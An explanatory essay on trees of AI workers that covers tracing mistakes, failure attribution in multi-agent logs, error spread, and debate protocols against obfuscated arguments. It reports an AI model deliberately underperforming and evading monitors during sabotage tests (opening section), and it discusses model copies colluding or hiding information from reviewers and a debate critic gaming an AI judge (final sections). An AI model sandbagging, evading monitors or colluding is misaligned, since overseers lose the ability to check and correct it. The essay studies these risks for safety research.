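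Researchers call a model monitorable if someone who reads its reasoning can tell when it is doing something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

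OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers from this that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because the model can do those without writing much down. But a finely divided tree is made up of such tasks. If OpenAI is right, the reasoning inside a node would be least reliable as evidence in the trees that give reviewers the smallest steps to check.

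Some models may do more of their reasoning without words. According to the news site Forkast, Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which makes its reasoning less legible. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a separate family of models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times before producing text. The answer comes from those internal states, and any intermediate text is only a readout of them. If every node in a tree worked like this, a reviewer could still read all the questions and answers, but she would have to judge each answer without an account of how the node reached it. She could easily check a leaf that returns 1,505,700 for 300 × 5019, but it would be much harder to check one that returns "most residents would accept the longer walk".

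## How well a mistake can be traced to one subtree

Even when workers write down their real reasons, some of those reasons will be wrong. If each of the 121 nodes has a 1% chance of a new mistake, as assumed earlier, about 30% of trees contain no mistakes, 36% contain exactly one, and 34% contain two or more. A reviewer who can identify the faulty node doesn't have to discard the whole tree. If the mistake is in the bottom row, a new worker can answer that one question, and workers can then redo the answers at the four nodes above it and at any node whose question quoted the wrong answer. If the reviewer knows only that the final answer is wrong, the mistake could be at any of the 121 nodes.

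### Following wrong answers down the tree

Suppose the reviewer learns that the root's answer is wrong. For each child of the root, she judges whether its answer is right for the question it received. When she finds a wrong answer, she moves to that child and judges its children the same way. She stops at a node whose answer is wrong although all its children's answers are right, or at a wrong leaf, which has no children.

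The search always ends, because each step goes one level down the tree. By the composition proof, a wrong root means that some leaf is wrong, or that some parent is wrong even though its children's answers are right. The search always ends at such a node, so it always finds a real mistake.

In the 121-node tree, the reviewer judges at most three answers at each of four levels, or 12 in all. If the root made the mistake, she judges only three. The average is about eight if every node is equally likely to be at fault, there is only one mistake, and she takes the children in random order. If there are several mistakes, the search finds one. She has it corrected, has the nodes above it redo their answers, and searches again if the root is still wrong.

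When each answer is judged against its own question, a bad question counts as the mistake of the parent who asked it. If a parent needs the length of a rush-hour trip but asks about evenings, "80 minutes" is a correct answer to the question asked, so the search for the mistake stops at the parent. The search also stops at the root when the root misses a conflict between its subtrees, such as the different bus frequencies in the earlier transit example. The root did make a mistake, but replacing only the root worker can't repair the tree, because one of the subtrees has to be redone.

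### Algorithmic debugging

The method comes from programming. Ehud Shapiro developed it in his Yale thesis, which MIT Press published as *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983). Each node in the tree is a procedure call, and its children are the calls it makes. The debugger asks the programmer whether particular results are right until it finds the faulty procedure. In *Divide-and-query and subterm dependency tracking in the Mercury declarative debugger*, MacLarty, Somogyi and Brown (2005) define a bug as "correct children + erroneous parent".

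Caballero, Riesco and Silva, in *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging*, credit Shapiro with two ways of choosing which node to ask about. Single stepping starts with the leaves and works upwards, so the programmer judges a parent only after all its children have passed. Divide-and-query is more efficient. It picks a node whose subtree contains about half of the remaining suspect nodes. If that node's answer is wrong, the search continues inside its subtree; otherwise, it excludes the whole subtree.

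In the 121-node tree, divide-and-query reduces the worst case only from 12 judgments to 10, because the largest subtree below the root has 40 nodes and the first judgment can't split the tree evenly. It helps much more in a lopsided tree. If 121 workers formed a chain in which each delegated to one other, working down from the top could take 120 judgments, while divide-and-query would take at most seven.

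These low counts assume a reviewer who can recognise a right answer at any level. Near the top, she has to judge whether one transit design is more useful than another, and people built the tree because nobody could judge such questions directly. Single stepping avoids these hard judgments. By the time she reaches a parent, its children have passed, so she only has to do a local check, but she may need 120 of these checks to find the mistake. Outside evidence can make some of the hard judgments easier, as when a line has been running for a year and the city has counted its passengers.

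A reviewer who knows which part of an answer is wrong can find the mistake faster. MacLarty describes a debugger that lets the programmer mark the wrong part of a result and then jumps to the place that computed it. In many cases, a few such jumps are enough to find the bug. Similarly, if a transit report gives a plausible cost but an absurd number of buses, the reviewer can trace that number back through the answers it came from and ignore the rest.

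Mistaken judgments can send the search into the wrong subtree or stop it too soon. If each judgment is right 95% of the time, all 12 are right only 54% of the time. Taking the majority view of three reviewers at each node would raise this to about 92% if the reviewers' errors were independent, but it would require 36 judgments instead of 12.

### A slip and a hidden message

The multiplication tree for 351 × 5019 is small enough to test the search on two faults. In the first, the worker on 50 × 5019 writes the last three digits in the wrong order and returns 250,095. In the second, the worker on 300 × 5019 tells her in an unrecorded message that the second number is really 5091, so she returns 50 × 5091.

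| Node | Correct run | Misordered digits | Hidden message |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First child, 300 × 5019 | 1,505,700 | 1,505,700 | 1,505,700 |
| Second child, 50 × 5019 | 250,950 | 250,095 | 254,550 |
| Third child, 1 × 5019 | 5,019 | 5,019 | 5,019 |
| Root, 351 × 5019 | 1,761,669 | 1,760,814 | 1,765,269 |

After the digits are misordered, the reviewer finds the first child's answer right and the second child's wrong. The second child has no children, so the search ends after two judgments at the worker who made the mistake.

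After the hidden message, the reviewer makes the same two judgments and again blames the second child. She is correct in the narrow sense that this worker did return a wrong answer. But the false number came from the first child, whose own question and answer are faultless. If the reviewer has a new worker redo 50 × 5019 without the message, the root answer is correct and the repair seems to have worked. However, the first child remains in use and may mislead another worker in the next run.

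MacLarty and colleagues say that algorithmic debugging works well only for purely declarative programs, in which a procedure's result depends on its inputs and not on data that other procedures may have changed. A strict tree places the same restriction on its workers.

If the message were logged, the reviewer could see that it is false and trace it to its sender, but each logged message is one more text she has to judge during the search.

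### Ought's test with film reviews

Ought tested whether people can do the easier kind of judgment, checking one step at a time. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), Ought staff read film reviews by Roger Ebert. For each review, one of them wrote a claim that they considered at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The same person then supported the claim with a tree of subclaims, each with short quotations from the review under it. Someone else added quotations meant to undermine each step.

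The judges saw one step each and never the whole review. Those given the top step had to say how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true, which is the local check the composition proof relies on. Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false. The two-level versions contained 207 steps, or about four per tree. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, 1,552 on these steps and the rest on simpler versions with one level of evidence or none.

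Ought combined the judgments by a weakest-link rule, accepting a claim only if every step in the tree passed. With the settings that worked best for two-level trees, a step passed if nearly the lowest of its judges' estimates was above 23%, so one sceptical judge could get a claim rejected. Ought accepted 11 claims under this rule, of which 10 were true (a precision of 0.91). But it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, so recall (the share of true claims accepted) was only 0.42.

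The precision figure is less reliable because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. With a more lenient way of combining the estimates and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60, when about half of all the claims were true. The results also don't show that two levels of evidence worked better than one. But the evidence did help, since judges who saw a claim without any did no better than chance.

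A weakest-link rule rejects a larger share of flawless trees as trees grow. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps would reject about 70% of flawless 121-node trees. If the workers also made mistakes at 1% of nodes, and she caught every one, about half of the steps she flagged would be sound.

Ought's judges disagreed widely about the same steps, though Ought had expected that asking several judges would smooth out occasional errors. The judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was above 50% on most of the false claims and subclaims. A majority vote can't correct an error that most reviewers share, so the calculation above for three independent reviewers is optimistic.

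Under the more lenient settings, nine false claims got through, and in eight of them judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a film reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Neither subclaim showed that the politics were the reason for the excitement, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The person arguing against the claim could reply only with quotations, and no quotation could show that this link was missing. Someone reviewing an amplification tree could at least write the objection down, if they noticed it.

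Ought measured whether judges caught false claims, not whether they identified the step where the argument went wrong. The closest evidence is how often a tree had a step that stood out as very weak, with a combined estimate below 25%. Nine of the 25 trees for false claims had such a step, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims, so most trees for false claims had none.

### Finding faults in the logs of AI agents

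*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating AI agents. The task is to identify the decisive error, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed, and the agent that made it.

GPT-4o identified the agent at fault in at most 53.5% of cases, when it read the whole log at once. It identified the exact step in at most 14.2%, when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it labeled a mistake. Both figures average over runs in which the model had the correct answer to the task and runs in which it didn't.

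Zhang and colleagues also tried a binary search, in which the model repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the error. This resembles divide-and-query, except that the model had to decide which half of a long conversation contained a mistake it hadn't yet found, while the reviewer of a tree decides whether one answer is right for one question. Binary search was usually worse than reading step by step at finding the exact step. All three methods' accuracy at this task fell to nearly 0% on logs of 93 to 130 steps, about the number of nodes in the 121-node tree.

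People find the task hard too. The three experts who labelled the failures spent about 84 hours on them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They also had to apply a particular definition of blame. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* uses a different one, which blames an agent for missing a mistake it was supposed to catch. The tree search passes over a parent that accepted a bad answer and goes on to the child that gave it, which is useful for repairing the answer but less useful for finding out why the parent's check failed.

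Several methods from 2026 first rebuild a graph of which steps relied on which, then search it:

- CHIEF, from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, divides the log into subtasks and writes down what success in each would look like. It looks for subtasks that fell short, then for the agent and the step responsible, which makes it the closest of the three to the tree search.
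- Adaptive Influence Graphs, from Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, use one model to draw links from earlier steps to the later ones that inherited their errors. A second model follows the links backwards and checks them against the log.
- DCFA, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, builds a similar graph and then estimates how the result would change if someone corrected each suspect step.

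The table shows the share of Who&When failures in which each method identified the exact step where the mistake occurred, without being given the task's correct answer. The short logs have at most 10 steps and the long ones average about 52.

| Method | Model | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random guess | none | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | GPT-4o | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% |
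| Whole log at once | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Step by step | Claude Opus 5 | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF | Claude Opus 5 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

DCFA isn't in the table because it uses the correct answer. It averaged 44.8% on short logs and 20.7% on long ones across six models. The best earlier method averaged 32.3% and 16.7% in the same tests.

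Much of the progress since 2025 came from better models. On short logs, Claude Opus 5 reading the plain log did more than three times as well as GPT-4o had. Adding structure raised that score by 8.8 points, or 11 more logs out of 125. On long logs, the best graph method named the right step in 17 of 58 cases, and Opus 5 reading step by step did so in 15.

Bakish and colleagues found that grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, helped weaker models far more than Opus 5. On short logs, it raised accuracy from 19.8% to 45.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 20.6% to 48.4% for the older Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 46.4% to 48.8% for Opus 5. When Sonnet 4 picked the wrong step in a plain log, it still named the right agent 76% of the time. Its main difficulty was finding the exact step, and the grouping may have helped it keep track of its place in the log.

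A graph can also reduce some kinds of accuracy. When CHIEF's developers gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the graph without the guided search, its accuracy at identifying the exact step in long logs rose from 5.2% to 19.0%, but its accuracy at identifying the agent fell from 50.0% to 37.9%. They suspect that the graph held too much information for the model to use without guidance. With Opus 5, CHIEF did slightly worse than simply reading the whole log.

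So structure helps an AI reviewer, most clearly when the reviewer is weak and the log is short. But none of these experiments tests a strict tree. The agents in Who&When worked through shared conversations, and a model had to guess the links afterwards from logs that show what agents wrote but not what they read. A strict tree records the true links as it runs, so its reviewer might do better than these figures suggest, but nobody has measured how much better.

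Evidence also suggests that a complete log helps trace mistakes, apart from any benefit of tree structure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* collected 220 failures with everything each agent had read, and compared results with and without that information. When a model could look up parts of the log as needed, adding both the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised its accuracy at identifying the exact step from 17% to 30%. The paper also classifies at least 21% of the Who&When failures as impossible for anyone to diagnose reliably from the agents' outputs alone. A strict tree would supply the missing inputs, as would any other system with a complete log.

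Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the systems, Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator plans the work and directs the other agents. The model found 8% of the decisive errors made in the first third of a run and 52% of those made in the last third. Early errors were often in the plan and were noticed only when later work failed. In a tree, such errors are bad questions near the root. The search starts there, so it is well suited to finding them if the reviewer can tell that the children answered their questions correctly.

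### How errors spread between agents

A mistake is harder to trace once many agents have repeated it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i accepts a false claim in round t. Then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that an agent who accepts the claim passes it to a reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. For a group in which everyone reads everyone, the researchers estimated β at 0.37. One believer would then convince a reader 37% of the time in a round, and three believers would do so 75% of the time, because 1 − 0.63³ is about 0.75. Extra links spread an error faster by exposing each agent to it more often.

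Xie and colleagues measured how an error spreads through groups of agents built with six popular frameworks. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In star-shaped groups, it spread to all the workers once the central agent had accepted it. In groups where all the agents could read one another, it reached nearly all of them within three messages. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually accepted the error, even in some groups that included a reviewer.

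In the star-shaped groups, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent, while one planted in an outer worker reached 15.9% of agents in one framework and 9.7% in the other. Where an error starts should matter in a strict tree too. If parents don't copy answers into new questions, a false claim from a leaf can reach only the four nodes above it, while a false premise in the root's questions can reach all 120 nodes below.

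The results don't show that lateral links always make errors spread further. In a layered group without them, 92.0% of agents ended up accepting the error, compared with 82.3% in a layered group with them. But Xie and colleagues also describe the group without lateral links as a chain, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too. They included the group with lateral links to test their model, not to measure the links' effect.

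The order of events matters more to a reviewer than the final share. Once every agent has repeated the false notice, their latest messages look alike, so the reviewer can trace it to its source only with a record of who wrote what first. Early detection also leaves less to undo. In one workflow, an average of 1.0 rounds of work were contaminated before an intervention at step 2, compared with 3.9 before one at step 6.

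### A direct test of tracing

Existing studies don't separate the effects of how workers communicate from those of how the record presents their work. Researchers would have to do so to find out whether banning side channels makes mistakes easier to trace. They could use two conditions from the experiment proposed earlier, the strict tree and the tree with recorded messages between siblings, and show reviewers each transcript either with links from every text to its source or as a plain chronological list. In a third condition, siblings would exchange messages that the researchers kept out of the record.

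The researchers would plant one mistake in a transcript, either in an answer, in a question or, where siblings could talk, in a message between them. They would then confirm that correcting the mistake made the root answer correct. Some transcripts should instead contain the model's own mistakes, since planted ones may be easier to notice, and some should contain no mistakes, to reveal false alarms. Some reviewers should know the correct answer to the root question and others should have only the transcript, because the fast search depends on judgments that reviewers without the answer may be unable to make.

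The researchers should report how often reviewers find the exact node separately from how often they find the right main subtree. Random guessing would find the right node in a 121-node tree less than 1% of the time, but the right one of the three main subtrees about a third of the time, so a reviewer could do well on the subtree score while rarely finding the mistake. The researchers should also have new workers redo the blamed node and everything that relied on it, then run the system again on similar problems, because the first repair can succeed while the source of the error remains, as with the hidden message.

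Detecting a 10-point difference in either score would again take about 390 transcripts per condition, roughly twice as many as Who&When contains in total. If reviewers traced mistakes equally well in both kinds of tree when the record had links, the need to trace mistakes would justify complete records but not a ban on messages. If they did clearly better with the strict tree, that would be evidence for the ban.

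## Whether every step can pass review while the answer is wrong

A reviewer can trace a mistake only if she recognises it when she reaches it, and a local check shows only that a step looks right. The 121-node tree could therefore pass every local check and still give the wrong answer.

### Failures that no node can see

Ought worries that a large tree may fail even when every worker does her best and no single node shows a mistake, because nobody sees the whole tree. Suppose a worker in the bottom row of the transit tree estimates that the network needs 100 buses, and the worker at each of the four nodes above her adds 10% to be safe. Each addition is reasonable, so each reviewer approves it. The answer at the root is then about 146 buses, which includes a 46% margin that nobody chose.

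Ought's remedy is reflection, a command that turns the whole tree of workspaces into data. A worker who uses it can create other workers to examine the data and count, for example, how often someone has added a margin to the number of buses. They can split the count between them, since each only has to compare one node's figure with its child's.

If the data also cover the nodes above a worker, she can look up things she would otherwise have to ask, such as which unit her parent wants. Ought thinks this could replace some communication if the important information is in the workspaces and not in people's heads. But looking upwards is a side channel, and it weakens the isolation that kept irrelevant facts from influencing the workers, so the worker on waiting times could now discover that the mayor prefers trams.

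Designers could avoid this by waiting until the tree has finished, then giving a second strict tree a new question, such as "Does this computation contradict itself?", with a pointer to the complete transcript. The inspection would then not affect the original workers.

But the second tree may have the same weakness as the first. Ought calls this a bootstrapping problem. If workers could understand a large computation piece by piece, they could use that ability to remove whatever stops them from solving hard problems piece by piece. However, they may be unable to understand the computation until someone has removed it.

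A general inspection for contradictions could be hard to carry out. The transcript of the 121-node tree contains 242 texts, which form 29,161 pairs. An inspector who reads eight texts, as many as the longest local check covers, can compare 28 pairs, so checking every pair would take at least 1,042 inspectors. They could still miss a conflict among three texts. Summaries would reduce the reading, but whoever writes a summary has to decide what to leave out before anyone knows which details conflict. Reflection is therefore most useful when someone knows what to look for, such as a repeated margin or two different bus frequencies.

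### Questions that nobody asked

Suppose the root's sub-questions cover usefulness, costs and risks, but not whether the city owns the land for the new depot. All three answers may be correct, but the root's verdict doesn't follow from them. A reviewer who sees a sensible list of topics may well approve it anyway.

Wentworth thinks an observer can't detect this kind of omission without already knowing what to look for. He concludes that if a team can't work out beforehand what HCH needs in order to avoid such omissions, it shouldn't expect to work it out with HCH's help.

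Wentworth's critic replies that nobody can list every precaution in advance, which is why the system has capable people in it. The critic trusts them partly because someone in the discussion had found a remedy for each problem raised. Wentworth accepts that his argument applies equally to a person thinking alone. But he says that people have no alternative to their own reasoning, while anyone who replaces it with another procedure should ask whether that procedure makes omissions more likely.

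An observer can sometimes estimate how much an answer leaves out, even if she doesn't know what is missing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Designers could similarly give the same question to two separate trees. If one answer lists 12 risks and the other 10, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. The two lists together contain 14, so they have probably missed about one. This assumes that the omissions in one list are independent of those in the other. If both trees tend to miss the same risks, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

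Lateral messages between siblings would help with some of these failures, such as the conflict over bus frequencies. But they would make little difference to repeated margins, which build up between parents and children. A worker also couldn't send a question that nobody had thought of, though a chance remark might prompt one.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

Reviewers can also know that an answer is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Researchers found this problem while studying debate, a method proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems argue about a question, and a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. In recursive versions, the debaters keep dividing the disputed claim, so the judge follows one path through a tree of claims and never reads the rest. The method works only if the honest debater can lead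 the judge to the flaw.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics problems under such rules, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. They had fixed several other problems, such as evasive answers and ambiguous claims, but found no fix for this one.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably say which could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to reject this argument because its steps are so obviously harder than the original question, which wasn't true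 of the physics arguments.

They also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, whether or not A is true. The debater then supports each with two further statements, chosen so that the bottom row still contains only one falsehood. After ten rounds, one of the argument's 1,024 steps is false, and neither debater knows which.

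A judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones are often long. Barnes and Christiano show two honest argument trees that each have around 30 nodes even with less than half of the tree expanded. To side with the honest debater at the bottom of such a tree, a judge often has to be at least 99% confident in a step. Barnes and Christiano think this requirement is probably unreasonable.

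A reply in the comments, apparently from Barnes, extends the problem to amplification, where the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a tree with questions that the model doesn't know how to answer. An observer can't always distinguish this tree from a well-divided tree with a right answer without unpacking all of it. Even an honest worker could have the same effect by guessing wrong on one question.

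The search from the root fails here because the reviewer can't tell which intermediate answer is wrong and has to guess which child to follow at each level. With ten two-way choices, she would reach the false step once in 1,024 attempts on average.

### What random checks can find

Reviewers who can't follow the flaw down the tree can still check steps at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and reviewers have time to check 100 of them and always recognise a bad step when they check it.

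| Flawed steps among 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one in 100 checks |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | more than 99% |

Choosing which steps to check more cleverly doesn't help in the worst case. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove a limit that applies to any method of checking, even with an honest debater's help. If all 1,000 steps of an argument have to hold and the method uses 100 human judgments, there is always a flawed version of the argument that the method accepts at a rate within 10 percentage points of its rate for the sound one. The proof assumes that the only way to learn how a person would judge a step is to ask them.

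Reading every step would find the flaw, and this may be feasible for 1,000 steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that people with enough resources to check every step don't need an elaborate debate, because they can have the whole argument written out and run an AI checker over it. A strict tree that has been run in full is already such an argument. But according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a calculation that is short for an AI can become far too long to produce when it is broken into steps that a human can judge. Reviewers would then have no full transcript to check.

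Another solution is to make the answer depend less on any one step. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies computations whose result stays the same if a small share of the human judgments in them are wrong. A wrong result then requires many wrong judgments, so spot checks can find one. In the paper's most efficient method, the number of judgments a checker needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the share of judgments that can be wrong without changing the result. The method needs only one AI system, not two debaters, but it assumes that a dishonest system has limited computing power. It also requires an exact description of how the judgments combine, which a comparison of transit designs doesn't have.

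Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. A strict tree allows this, but if every parent in the 121-node tree gave each of her three questions to three separate workers, the tree would grow to 7,381 nodes.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one subclaim, marks its estimate as too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in the next round. At the end, a human judges one small claim.

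The prover gains points for correctly naming the direction of an error and loses points for naming it wrongly. In the last round, the human judgment reveals the error. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. The number of points at stake increases each round, so an honest prover that eventually exposes an inconsistency gains more than it lost earlier.

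Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, and neither system can identify which one is false. The estimator assigns each a 90% chance of being true and also predicts that exactly one is false, which fits its low estimate for the main claim. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 if the human finds the subclaim true and loses 0.9 otherwise. Because the estimator spread the probability of error evenly across the subclaims, the prover's average gain from betting is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and it can't profit from the hidden flaw.

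An honest prover can win only if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and can find a stable way to divide the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer must change with probability at most ρε. If the claim is that more than half of studies show a drug works, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4. If a claim is true only when all q of its subclaims are true, ρ is q, the worst possible value for q subclaims.

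The protocol therefore rejects some true but delicate arguments to avoid rewarding false ones, much as Ought's weakest-link rule did with film reviews. The guarantees hold only on average over many questions, not for each one, and only if training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator has adapted to the prover. The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors in human judgment as an open problem. In July 2026, they published a correction to their main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

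The newer protocol from Li and colleagues works for the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds for every question. One system divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Its opponent can win at once by showing that the division is too delicate. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the example with two-thirds of the studies, if the majority claim is false, at least a quarter of the studies counted as supporting it don't, so a random pick from the counted studies has at least a one-in-four chance of hitting a false subclaim.

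A debate of d rounds catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and four rounds, this is 1 in 256, so about 770 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. If each claim rested on 99 studies, an exhaustive search would cover about 96 million claims at the bottom level. Debate has no such advantage in the 121-node tree if every parent depends on all three children being right, because ρ is then 3 and 3⁴ is 81, the number of leaves. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

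Attempts to train AI systems this way have had mixed results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as provers and estimators on questions about long passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the theory. They used small models and shallow trees, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

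A simpler kind of debate has worked better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one system solve mathematics problems and another criticise the solutions before an AI judge. Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. But the critic tried to sway the judge with capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws, and the researchers had to limit how much it could write. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on advice from a single AI only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Neither result shows that debate can deal with a flaw that both sides are unable to find.

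Lateral messages between the workers wouldn't help reviewers find such a flaw, because nobody has the information to send. They could make the problem slightly worse by adding texts that have to be right. If each of the 1,000 steps also relied on one message, reviewers who checked 100 of the 2,000 texts would find a single flaw only 5% of the time. Workers could make the answer more robust by using messages to double-check each other, but a parent can arrange the same checks by giving a question to several children.

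### Copies that agree without communicating

Redundancy helps only if the workers don't all make the same mistakes, and in an amplification tree they may all be copies of one model. Suppose three workers answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 5% of the time, and the parent takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. But if half of each worker's errors come from a misunderstanding that all copies share, the majority is wrong at least 2.5% of the time, no matter how many copies answer.

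Reviewers can share the misunderstanding too. If an AI reviewer is a copy of the workers, it may approve a bad step for the same reason a worker wrote it, and then even checking all 1,000 steps won't reveal the flaw. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a commenter suggests that a critic from the same model family as the judge might miss the same errors. This is still a conjecture, which the researchers planned to test by pairing models from different families.

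Copies can also make matching choices without communicating. Two workers who each have to assume a bus frequency may both choose 10 minutes because their model usually does. This would be useful in the transit tree, since their answers would fit together, but it would also hide that neither had a reason for choosing 10 minutes. In a worse case, all the workers might leave out the same inconvenient fact and all the AI reviewers might excuse the omission, with no message between them in the transcript.

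Debate can have the same problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that it gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win, and that systems whose aims differ somewhat from their developers' could easily collude to fool the judge. They hope to prevent this by starting with models that aren't inclined to collude and training them to compete.

The questions and answers may also carry information that a reviewer doesn't see. A parent can word a question in many ways that mean the same to a human, but a copy of the parent might respond to them differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list information hidden in subclaims as another problem for future work.

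Designers can reduce these risks by using models from different developers as workers and reviewers, and by having people review some of the steps. Models trained on similar data may still share errors, so reviewers also need some questions with answers known from an independent source. Short answers in a fixed format would leave less room for hidden information, but they would also omit useful detail. Reviewers can also compare answers across many runs, which may reveal a pattern even if each answer looks normal.

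Lateral messages would probably make this kind of failure worse. They would give workers more text in which to hide information and more recipients for it. They would also make agreement between workers weaker evidence, since one worker may have persuaded the others. A strict tree limits both effects, but it can't remove errors that the copies shared before any of them received a question.
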